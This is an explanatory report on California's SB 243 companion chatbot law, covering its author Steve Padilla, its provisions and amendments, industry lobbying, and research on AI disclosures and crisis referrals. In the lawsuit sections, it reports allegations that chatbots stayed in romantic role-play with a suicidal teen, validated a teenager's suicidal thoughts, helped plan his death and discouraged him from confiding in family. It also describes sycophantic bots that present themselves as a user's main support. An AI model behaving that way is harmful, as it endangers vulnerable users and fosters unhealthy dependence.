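# Steve Padilla and SB 243, California's Companion Chatbot Law

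## Who Steve Padilla is and why he wants chatbots regulated

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that converse like a person and that people can come to treat as a friend or romantic partner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly requires operators, the companies that make these chatbots available to Californians, to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, respond to talk of suicide and protect minors. Its author is Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from the San Diego area. He introduced the bill and negotiated its final wording with industry and the governor's office. He then wrote a second chatbot law, Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026 and which replaces part of SB 243. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*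 that the legislative session that produced Adam's Law keeps the state "at the forefront of AI regulation in the United States".

Padilla, who is no relation to U.S. senator Alex Padilla, came to the subject after a long career in local government. He was a police officer for thirteen years, including time as a detective. In 1994 he won a seat on the city council of Chula Vista, just south of San Diego, and became the first person of color to win city office there. He was mayor from 2002 to 2006, lost his bid for a second term, lost a council race by two votes in 2014, and returned to the council in 2016. He also served on the California Coastal Commission, which regulates development along the shore, from 2005 to 2007 and again from 2017.

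Padilla entered the state senate on December 5, 2022, for a term that ends on December 7, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Steve Padilla*. His district includes Chula Vista, the Imperial Valley and the Coachella Valley. In the June 2026 primary for the next term, he led Art Hodges, a Republican, by 63.7 percent to 36.3 percent, according to the unofficial June 9 count in the California Secretary of State's *State Senate District 18* (2026). Both advanced to the November ballot under California's top-two rule.

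Padilla's earliest AI bills were unrelated to children. In 2024 he introduced SB 892, which would have set standards for the AI services that state agencies buy, and SB 893, which proposed a public AI research hub. Neither became law. His 2025 bill SB 420, on automated systems that make or shape important decisions about people, had not become law when that year's session ended. Another senator, Bill Dodd, introduced the Generative AI Accountability Act of 2024 (SB 896), which among other things requires state agencies to tell people when generative AI is communicating with them about government services or benefits.

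Padilla has also introduced several bills on data centers, the computing hubs behind AI services. Some in Silicon Valley complained that these would make California less competitive, and labor unions worried about jobs. SB 243, by contrast, concerns what a commercial product does to the person using it. It includes a private right of action, which lets someone injured by a violation sue without waiting for the state to act.

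### What a companion chatbot is

When the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill in April 2025, its definition covered AI systems that talk with users in ordinary language and adapt their humanlike replies to what the user says. The systems also had to be capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across many conversations. These last two conditions narrow the definition most, because a bank's help bot also answers in plain English, but people don't use it for company. The definition also leaves out bots used only for customer service.

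Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce plausible replies. The user picks a ready-made persona or designs one, then talks to it by text or voice. Over time, the system picks up intimate details and preferences, and its replies become more personal. Users of Character.AI, one of the best-known services, have made millions of such bots, some of them imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to an NPR report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the analysis for the bill's first hearing.

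The same report found the services popular with preteens and teenagers. The companies describe them as outlets for emotional support, and the bots' messages are full of encouragement. The committee's staff acknowledged that, at their best, the products can improve a user's social skills, support learning or ease loneliness. In a 2024 essay for MIT Technology Review that the analysis reprints at length, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn attributed the appeal to what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot with no preferences of its own to reflect whatever the user believes it to be. The user gets affection on demand without having to give anything in return. Mahari and Pataranutaporn feared that people who grow used to this may lose some of their capacity for relationships with other humans, who expect something back.

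A product can fit this description without anyone selling it as a companion. One of the two deaths Padilla cites involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that many students use for homework.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. According to the CBS News article *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she says that he had a monthslong emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot called "Dany", after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that she learned of his conversations with it and other bots only after his death. She also alleges that Character.AI drew him in with addictive design and inappropriate content, and that the chatbot urged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

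Announcing the law in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote that the chatbot "was unable to respond with empathy or the resources necessary" when Setzer told it he was struggling. The chat excerpts that the Judiciary Committee's staff reprinted from The New York Times complicate that account somewhat. When Setzer raised the subject of suicide, the chatbot protested in character, as a fictional lover might, but in the excerpts it never referred him to a crisis line or broke from the role-play. SB 243's crisis protocol is meant to prevent this failure by requiring operators to have a procedure for keeping suicide and self-harm content out of their chatbots' replies and for directing users at risk to crisis services.

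Garcia became the bill's most visible supporter, appearing with Padilla at a press conference and testifying at several hearings. Her lawsuit against Google and Character.AI ended without a trial. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the matter for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April. The companies settled with other families at the same time, over claims including negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. The terms are not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

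Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a summary by their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project.

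The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* gives a fuller account of the allegations, though a partisan one, since the center advised the family's legal team. According to the study, Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and within months was confiding in it. The chatbot allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to his family, and kept the conversation going with follow-up questions even as the number of self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. If the flag figure is right, OpenAI's own systems were detecting the danger while the chatbot kept behaving as before.

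In their complaint, the parents also claim that OpenAI already had the technology to cut such conversations off, since it used it to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They are suing for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for the money, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The company wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse".

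On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve wrongful death suits against OpenAI in the California courts, including the Raines', and put them on hold until a trial judge could take them over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, more than two months before Adam Raine died, so Raine's death did not prompt the bill, although his name is now closely tied to California's chatbot legislation. The text that the Judiciary Committee considered on April 8 dated from March 28, and in his statement for that hearing Padilla pointed to Setzer's death.

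Raine's parents sued about two weeks before the final votes on SB 243, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature that August to urge safeguards. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on September 10, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3 the next day. It is impossible to say how many votes the case changed, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was carrying a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots (AB 1064), credited public outcry over such cases with helping it pass the legislature.

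### Padilla's argument

Padilla told the Senate that technology companies, if left unregulated, have a financial incentive to "capture young people's attention and hold it", even when children lose relationships with real people as a result. In his statement to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he also said that experts consider companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" and children especially vulnerable to them.

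The March 2025 text of the bill followed from this premise. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill at that stage, wrote that other digital products had long used such "variable rewards" to keep people engaged, often harming their mental health.

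The evidence that companion chatbots harm minors was mostly expert judgment. In a statement Padilla's office published with the news of the signing, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that companion chatbots "appear to be equally or even more addictive" than social media, and that addiction to social media had significantly raised the risk of suicide among minors. Her analogy may well be right, but it doesn't show how many teenagers become dependent on chatbots or how much worse off they are. Mahari and Pataranutaporn, who are also worried, described the spread of AI companions as a real-world experiment with uncertain effects. Padilla's bill reflects the same uncertainty. It requires operators to report each year on suicidal ideation among their users, which his office presented as a way to get "a more complete picture" of the harm.

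His second premise, about timing, also comes from social media. Lawmakers "missed a window" to set protections when social media first spread, he told Lima-Strong (2025) for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, and he did not want them to repeat the mistake with a technology whose impact he compared to that of the industrial revolution. He treated this lesson as already accepted and did not argue for it in detail. The committee's staff, perhaps unintentionally, supplied something closer to evidence. They listed two existing California laws to protect children online, one on addictive feeds and one on age-appropriate design, and noted that both were in litigation and under court injunctions. The state had passed these laws after the industry was well established, and in April 2025 it was still fighting in court to enforce them. An early law can also end up in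 court, though, and the staff flagged free speech problems in SB 243 itself.

Padilla also sees value in AI. In the same floor speech, he called chatbots "a powerful educational and research tool" and said that California's companies could lead the world in innovation without sacrificing children's health. So SB 243 leaves companion chatbots on the market, for minors as well as adults, and regulates how operators run them. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have kept them from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. Padilla supported that bill and saw no conflict between it and his own, which was largely about users of every age.

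In his statements on SB 243, Padilla says less about why a state should regulate chatbots rather than Congress. He told the Judiciary Committee that "our laws are falling behind" as AI advances, and his office repeatedly called the bill the first of its kind in the nation. That label needs some qualification because New York had already enacted a measure in May 2025 that requires AI companions to disclose that they are AI and follow a safety protocol when users discuss suicide.

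On the day the bill cleared the legislature, the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into seven technology companies over possible harms to children from their chatbots, as Senator Steve Padilla's office noted in *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. A U.S. Senate committee heard from bereaved parents later that month. Neither the inquiry nor the hearing imposed duties on anyone. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued for state action more bluntly than Padilla did, telling Lima-Strong that a law passed in California in effect "becomes the law of the United States". By then, Steyer wanted Newsom to sign AB 1064 and had given up on SB 243.

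That split reveals the last of Padilla's premises, that a partial law is better than none. He said he would have liked "the strongest possible protections we could have", but a bill protects nobody until the legislature passes it and the governor signs it, and he wanted rules that could be working by January 2026. This is hard to fault as a description of how laws get made, and the lopsided votes suggest that he had judged his colleagues correctly. It is a weaker answer to the pediatricians, who withdrew their support in September and warned that a diluted law could leave parents believing their children were safe when they were not. If they were right, a partial law could itself do some harm. Padilla replied by treating the law as a beginning. He told the Senate that its safeguards would become "the bedrock for further regulation as this technology develops", and within a year he had carried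 Adam's Law, with broader rules for minors, to the governor's desk.

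## What SB 243 requires and how it has worked

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Padilla called a bedrock, is a short law that added six sections, 22601 to 22606, to the state's Business and Professions Code. Some of its duties protect every user of a companion chatbot, and others apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor.

### Which chatbots the law covers

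The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee had the same elements. The law defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output, but the word "adaptive" probably rules out chatbots that follow a fixed script.

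The condition about social needs depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Adam's Law, a newer statute, uses the same definition. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to that statute, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that a chatbot can qualify even if nobody designed it for companionship. It may be enough that the chatbot can recall a user's past conversations and meet social needs when prompted. They expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

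The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill by Padilla, names ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among the chatbots the law covers. The committee's staff pointed out that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember earlier chats and flatter their users, and that Sam Altman has said ChatGPT can "act like a friend". Courts don't have to accept this reading, but it follows the law's wording closely.

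The statute then excludes three kinds of product. One is a bot that people use only for customer service, a company's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. OpenAI would struggle to fit ChatGPT into this exclusion, because a student may use it both for an essay and for comfort. Even a customer service bot might still be covered by the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the possibility that repeated dealings with the same customer could count as a sustained relationship.

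Video game bots are also exempt if they reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game character that can chat about the player's day at school doesn't qualify. The remaining exemption covers stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A manufacturer could lose this exemption by giving its speaker a more conversational model.

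### What operators owe every user

If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law*, by Levi, McTigue and Slawe, notes that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test. The operator of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend could plausibly argue that no reasonable adult would be fooled, and so it owes no notice, even to the occasional user who is fooled. The article advises companies to give the notice anyway, because leaving it out risks a lawsuit.

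Under SB 243, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a crisis protocol, and it must publish the details on its website. The protocol has to include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. Operators decide whether the chatbot should also repeat the referral, alert anyone else or end the conversation, because the law doesn't specify. Nearly a dozen states now have similar requirements, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, none of them sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

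Operators must also tell all users, including adults, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They must give this warning wherever users open the product.

### What operators owe minors they know about

Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three more duties, all of which Adam's Law repeals. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI, even if a reasonable person would not be misled. During continuing conversations, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours reminding the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York's law has the same interval but applies it to users of every age.

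The third duty is to take reasonable measures against two kinds of output: sexually explicit visual material, and direct statements telling the minor to take part in sexually explicit acts. Text-only sexual role-play seems to fall outside both prohibitions unless it includes such a direct statement. SB 300, the follow-up bill, proposed to replace the word "visual" with broader language and to drop the phrase about reasonable measures. Dropping that phrase would have made operators liable for prohibited content however hard they had tried to prevent it.

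All three duties depend on the word "knows", which the statute doesn't define. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, a law firm's note to clients, takes it to include cases where a company "reasonably should be aware" of a user's age, a standard called constructive knowledge. The Assembly committee's staff described SB 300 as clarifying that the duties require actual knowledge, meaning that the operator in fact knows. But the California pediatricians, writing in support of SB 300, praised it for establishing a constructive knowledge standard. Given these opposite readings, operators can hardly be sure which standard applies.

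Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, may settle the point for some products. Under the act, operating systems collect a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to app developers. Eichen and Leong explain that once a developer receives this signal, the law treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age bracket. The signal is less useful when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser.

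### Reports to the state

From July 1, 2027, operators must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's health department. They must state how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The reports may contain nothing else and must not identify users. The office will post the data online.

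The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) describes the department's plans to use the reports to track what kind of guidance chatbots give and how often, and to develop policy recommendations. The counts may be hard to interpret. A company will report many referrals if its software reacts to sad song lyrics, and few if it misses half of its users in distress. The counts also don't measure how many people were at risk or what happened to them.

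Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The legal newspaper Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Operators must take these measurements, but the results aren't among the items that the annual report may contain. Measurement can also reduce users' privacy, since operators may have to analyze conversations and keep sensitive mental health records to detect suicidal thoughts, the Future of Privacy Forum warns.

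### The right to sue, and a seven-hour example

The chapter relies on private lawsuits for enforcement and gives no state agency the power to fine operators. This private right of action sets it apart from California's 2018 law on disclosing bots, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can ask a court to order the operator to comply, and can recover attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The chapter preserves claims under other laws, so a family can still sue for wrongful death or over a defective product, as the Raines did.

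Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno chats on a companion app from noon until seven in the evening and gets no reminders. The operator knows her age because she gave her real date of birth when she signed up, so it owed her one reminder by three o'clock and another by six. If she can show that the missing reminders injured her, and the court counts each omission as a separate violation, she can recover at least $2,000. The statute doesn't define "violation", however, and a court that treated the whole afternoon as one violation would award her $1,000. If she could prove that the missing reminders caused $5,000 in medical bills, she would get the $5,000 instead.

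If the app never asked her age and the operator did not know she was 15, the operator did not have to send her reminders, so she recovers nothing for the seven hours. The operator still had to maintain the crisis protocol, give the suitability warning, and tell her that the chatbot was AI if a reasonable person would have been misled.

The hard case in between is a user who never gave her age but spent an hour complaining about her tenth-grade teachers. Under a constructive knowledge standard, the operator probably should have realized that she was a minor. If the law requires actual knowledge, the operator could answer that nobody at the company had read the chat. An operator that expects courts to require actual knowledge has a reason not to ask users their age.

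These sums are small for one user but grow with the number of users. If the same operator failed to remind 100,000 known minors once each, the minimum would be $100 million, provided that every one of them could show an injury. This potential liability is why lawyers took the law seriously from the start, and why the injury requirement matters so much.

### The record since January 2026

Several companies have published protocols or changed their products. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for its chatbot Pi, is dated ten days before the law took effect and cites the chapter the law added to California's code. When Inflection's systems detect talk of suicide or self-harm, Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to get support and links to local crisis services. It may also pause the conversation so the user takes a break.

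Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a similar protocol that doesn't mention SB 243. Automated systems in its consumer app scan for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and trigger a banner directing the user to services such as the 988 crisis line. Anthropic calls its approach evidence-based, citing in-house expertise, outside partners, established frameworks and observed use. Inflection AI promises to add new evidence-based methods as they appear. Neither protocol says how often the system misses someone at risk, so readers can confirm that a procedure exists but can't judge how well it works. Both companies also limit their chatbots to adults, so the law's duties to known minors largely don't apply to them.

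Character.AI went further, before the law took effect. In October 2025 it announced a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, and it planned to end their access to its AI companions on November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited regulatory scrutiny as at least part of the reason, but it also faced several lawsuits, so it is difficult to say how much SB 243 contributed. The state health department responded by advertising free counseling services, since some teenagers might take the loss badly. Google's motives are equally mixed. In 2026 it announced that Gemini would direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggested a possible crisis. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* connects this change with the growing number of lawsuits.

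Searches of web pages, news coverage and research preprints found no lawsuit that invokes SB 243 and no review of operators' compliance with it. There may be a lawsuit, since complaints in state courts can easily go unreported. In July 2026, three trade groups told the Assembly committee that SB 243 had "not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". The groups were opposing an expansion of the law, which gave them a reason to call it untested, but nothing in the public record contradicts them.

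Other lawsuits over chatbots have continued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, the first such case by a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In August the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression and self-harm among young users.

There are product tests but no compliance review. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. SB 243 requires a referral if a user "expresses" suicidal ideation, and people often express it indirectly. If the finding is right and Grok counts as a companion chatbot, its operator may be violating the law. However, the group was rating Grok's safety, not its compliance with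 the statute.

### Whether reminders and referrals change what people do

The case for telling people that a chatbot is AI assumes that knowing this will change how they respond. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, an experiment with 2,610 participants. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real interpersonal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. Some saw no label, some saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a stronger one warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

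The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including participants' trust in the chatbot, their conviction that they had been in the right, and their willingness to repair the relationship. The difference in willingness was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14, so even a modest benefit is unlikely. The stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably weaken its influence.

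This is good evidence that a bare disclosure won't do much, but the study has limits. Most participants were between 25 and 44, they had one short conversation each, and the researchers did not measure overuse or emotional dependence. Still, the result fits research quoted by the Assembly committee's staff, which found that users of companion chatbots often know they aren't talking to a person and value the relationship anyway. A notice may do more if it reveals something the user doesn't already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. SB 243 requires no disclosure of that kind.

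In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may even make people feel worse if they turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. They think the risk is smaller in less emotional conversations. The paper presents no experimental evidence for this, and they call for research on how best to deliver the reminders.

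Even less evidence supports the break prompt. A search of research preprints found no trial of break prompts in chatbots, at three hours or any other interval. This matters for policy and in court, where the 15-year-old in Fresno would have to show that the missing reminders caused her injury. A study in which reminders got teenagers to log off would help her.

Crisis referrals predate chatbots, and their record has not been very encouraging. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that only a minority of people call a crisis line when they see information about it while searching online about suicide. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it but, on average, not their behavior.

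Nepal and colleagues therefore tested what chatbots do when a user declines a referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7 percent it came in the first reply. If SB 243 covers these chatbots, it requires them to make such referrals.

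The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the first refusal. Eight of the 17 stopped immediately in at least half of their conversations. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. The chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to Padilla's original concern about companion chatbots.

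The result for Claude seems to conflict with a March test in which Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when users pushed back. Both may be right, because Nepal and colleagues connected to the models directly, without the instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add, such as Anthropic's crisis banner. They also found that the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply but rarely mentioned outside help, which a tester could reasonably call holding firm. Companion apps may behave differently, and *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that no existing benchmark had tested companion apps and general-purpose models under identical conditions.

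Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicted that the law would lead chatbots to answer any hint of distress with crisis line numbers or to cut the user off. The study offers some evidence that chatbots don't cut users off. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in more than 80 percent of their replies after a refusal. The study can't show whether chatbots give out crisis line numbers at any hint of distress, because every simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Cutting people off could harm them if the chatbot was helping. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3 percent of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts.

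Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, but they suggest borrowing from crisis training for laypeople, which includes asking what is keeping the person from getting help. The chatbots did this in only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help. SB 243's annual reports, which count referrals, won't encourage operators to change this. A chatbot that repeats a hotline number ten times could add ten referrals to its operator's total, while one that gives the number once and asks why the user won't call would add one.

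## Why advocates, industry and the governor disagreed over SB 243

Operators must count referrals in their annual reports because of a late change to the bill. Until September 2025, SB 243 would have required them to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The amendments that replaced those counts also removed several of the bill's stronger provisions. As a result, Padilla lost the support of leading child-safety groups, and the bill became more acceptable to part of the industry.

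### How the bill changed

The version Padilla introduced on January 30, 2025 protected only minors. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), it already included the limits on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use, annual reports on suicidal thoughts among minors, and regular third-party audits.

Padilla amended the bill twice in March. He extended its protections to users of every age but limited them to companion chatbots, and he added the crisis protocol and the private right of action. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 on June 3. On July 3 he amended it again to require that the auditors be independent, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in April, and that operators publish a summary of the audit results.

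The bill had mostly been getting stricter until the amendments of September 4, six days before the Assembly's final vote, made it less strict. The table compares the two versions, using the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), which analyzes the July text, and the September update to that analysis.

| Subject | July 3 version | September 4 version |
|---|---|---|
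| Engagement | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | No provision |
| Audits | Regular independent audits with a public summary | No provision |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users if a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours only for known minors |
| Annual report | Suicidal thoughts expressed by users; mentions of suicide begun by the chatbot | Crisis referrals issued; descriptions of protocols |
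| Start of reporting | No delay | July 1, 2027 |
| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also business tools, some video game bots and some smart speakers |
| Sexual content | No provision | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |

The September version was weaker in some respects, but it added limits on sexual content and a reminder to take a break. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), both houses approved it within a week, the Assembly by 59 to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3.

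### Why child-safety groups withdrew their support

Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed SB 243 on February 3, mainly because the bill's reports would give the public "greater insight into the scale of harms". The group also welcomed the limits on engagement tactics. By September those limits had been removed and the first reports were nearly two years away. Common Sense withdrew its support just before the final votes, as did the advocacy group Tech Oversight California and the state's pediatricians. Lima-Strong reported that Mothers Against Media Addiction also stopped supporting the bill and accused tech groups of "dirty tricks" to dilute it.

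Sacha Haworth, executive director of Tech Oversight California, explained the group's decision in a letter to Padilla (Haworth, 2025, *SB 243*). Haworth objected to the exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting, and thought operators could easily ignore a duty that depended on actual knowledge of a user's age. Haworth mainly warned that the amended bill would give parents "a false sense of protection" and set a dangerous precedent for other states. The pediatricians made the same two arguments, and wrote that without the audits and other key protections SB 243 risked becoming "an empty gesture".

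False assurance would do harm if the law led parents to supervise their children less closely. Haworth offered no evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to get in advance. The complaint about audits looks stronger today, since an independent auditor could have tested whether operators' published protocols work.

Padilla answered that a bill protects nobody until it becomes law, which assumes that a stronger one would have failed. The voting record suggests the legislature was not the main obstacle. The Senate had already passed a version with audits and engagement limits, and three Assembly committees had approved the July text by 11 to 1, 9 to 1 and 13 to 1. Newsom's support was less certain. He had vetoed a major AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla's office had consulted the governor's on the latest amendments,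 and Padilla said the two offices had worked "very collaboratively".

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 a month later suggests that Padilla was right to worry, but it doesn't show that he had to make every concession he did. Lima-Strong did not report which changes the governor's office wanted, so Padilla may have been able to keep the audits by negotiating harder.

Some groups continued to support the bill. The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed eight supporters in July, and the Senate's final floor analysis listed three: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. The psychiatrists' letter praised the bill for tracking suicidal ideation "detected among minor users". That describes the January version, so their continued support may be weak evidence of what they thought of the final one.

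### How the industry split

TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, led the industry's opposition to SB 243. Its coalition objected mainly to the definition of a companion chatbot. The coalition argued that if a program could meet a user's "social needs" by running mock job interviews, or "sustain a relationship" by drawing on earlier questions, then ordinary assistants would need reminders and audits even though few people would mistake them for a human.

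The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that "social needs" is a psychological term for the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family. Interview practice doesn't replace any of these. The staff wanted the bill to cover general-purpose chatbots because people become attached to those too, and cited a New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The staff had the better argument about risk, but the industry reasonably objected to the wording, which could cover an assistant that most people use for spreadsheets.

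The coalition also opposed the private right of action, arguing that a glitch that delayed one reminder could expose a company to a lawsuit. It wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, so that companies would have one regulator to ask for guidance. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff answered that the bill's injury requirement would rule out suits over a missed notice that harmed nobody. At the committee's July 15 hearing, Padilla conceded that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but said that people needed a remedy specific to this harm, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). The injury requirement largely addresses the glitch example, but a small company would still have to pay to get a weak case dismissed.

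After the September amendments, industry groups no longer agreed on SB 243. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, came to prefer it to AB 1064. The Chamber's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called Padilla's bill "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet acknowledged that SB 243 set clearer rules than AB 1064 but still had "concerns with its approach". The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It argued that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies would struggle to handle.

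Although CCIA preferred SB 243 to AB 1064, it didn't endorse SB 243. CCIA (2025) announced in July that its policy manager, Aodhan Downey, would testify against SB 243 because the bill "casts too wide a net". By September, Downey was calling it "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. But the Senate's final floor analysis, which lists positions as of September 10, still includes CCIA among the formal opponents, alongside TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Civil Justice Association of California.

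Lima-Strong reviewed state filings on lobbying of the California legislature in the first half of 2025. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense reported more than $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These totals cover many bills, so they don't show how much any group spent on chatbots, and they don't include the late-summer fight over the two bills.

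Advertising is easier to connect to a particular bill than lobbying is. In the three months before September 23, the American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads about California politics, including over two dozen against AB 1064. TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on ads against AB 1064 by then. After the veto, Common Sense Media blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The four industry groups spent about $500,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, across all their bills. The campaign could still have cost millions, because that sum leaves out the third quarter and any spending by individual companies.

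### The free speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, opposed SB 243 for a different reason, arguing that the bill would violate the First Amendment. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content. To pass this test, which most laws fail, the state must have a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than that purpose requires.

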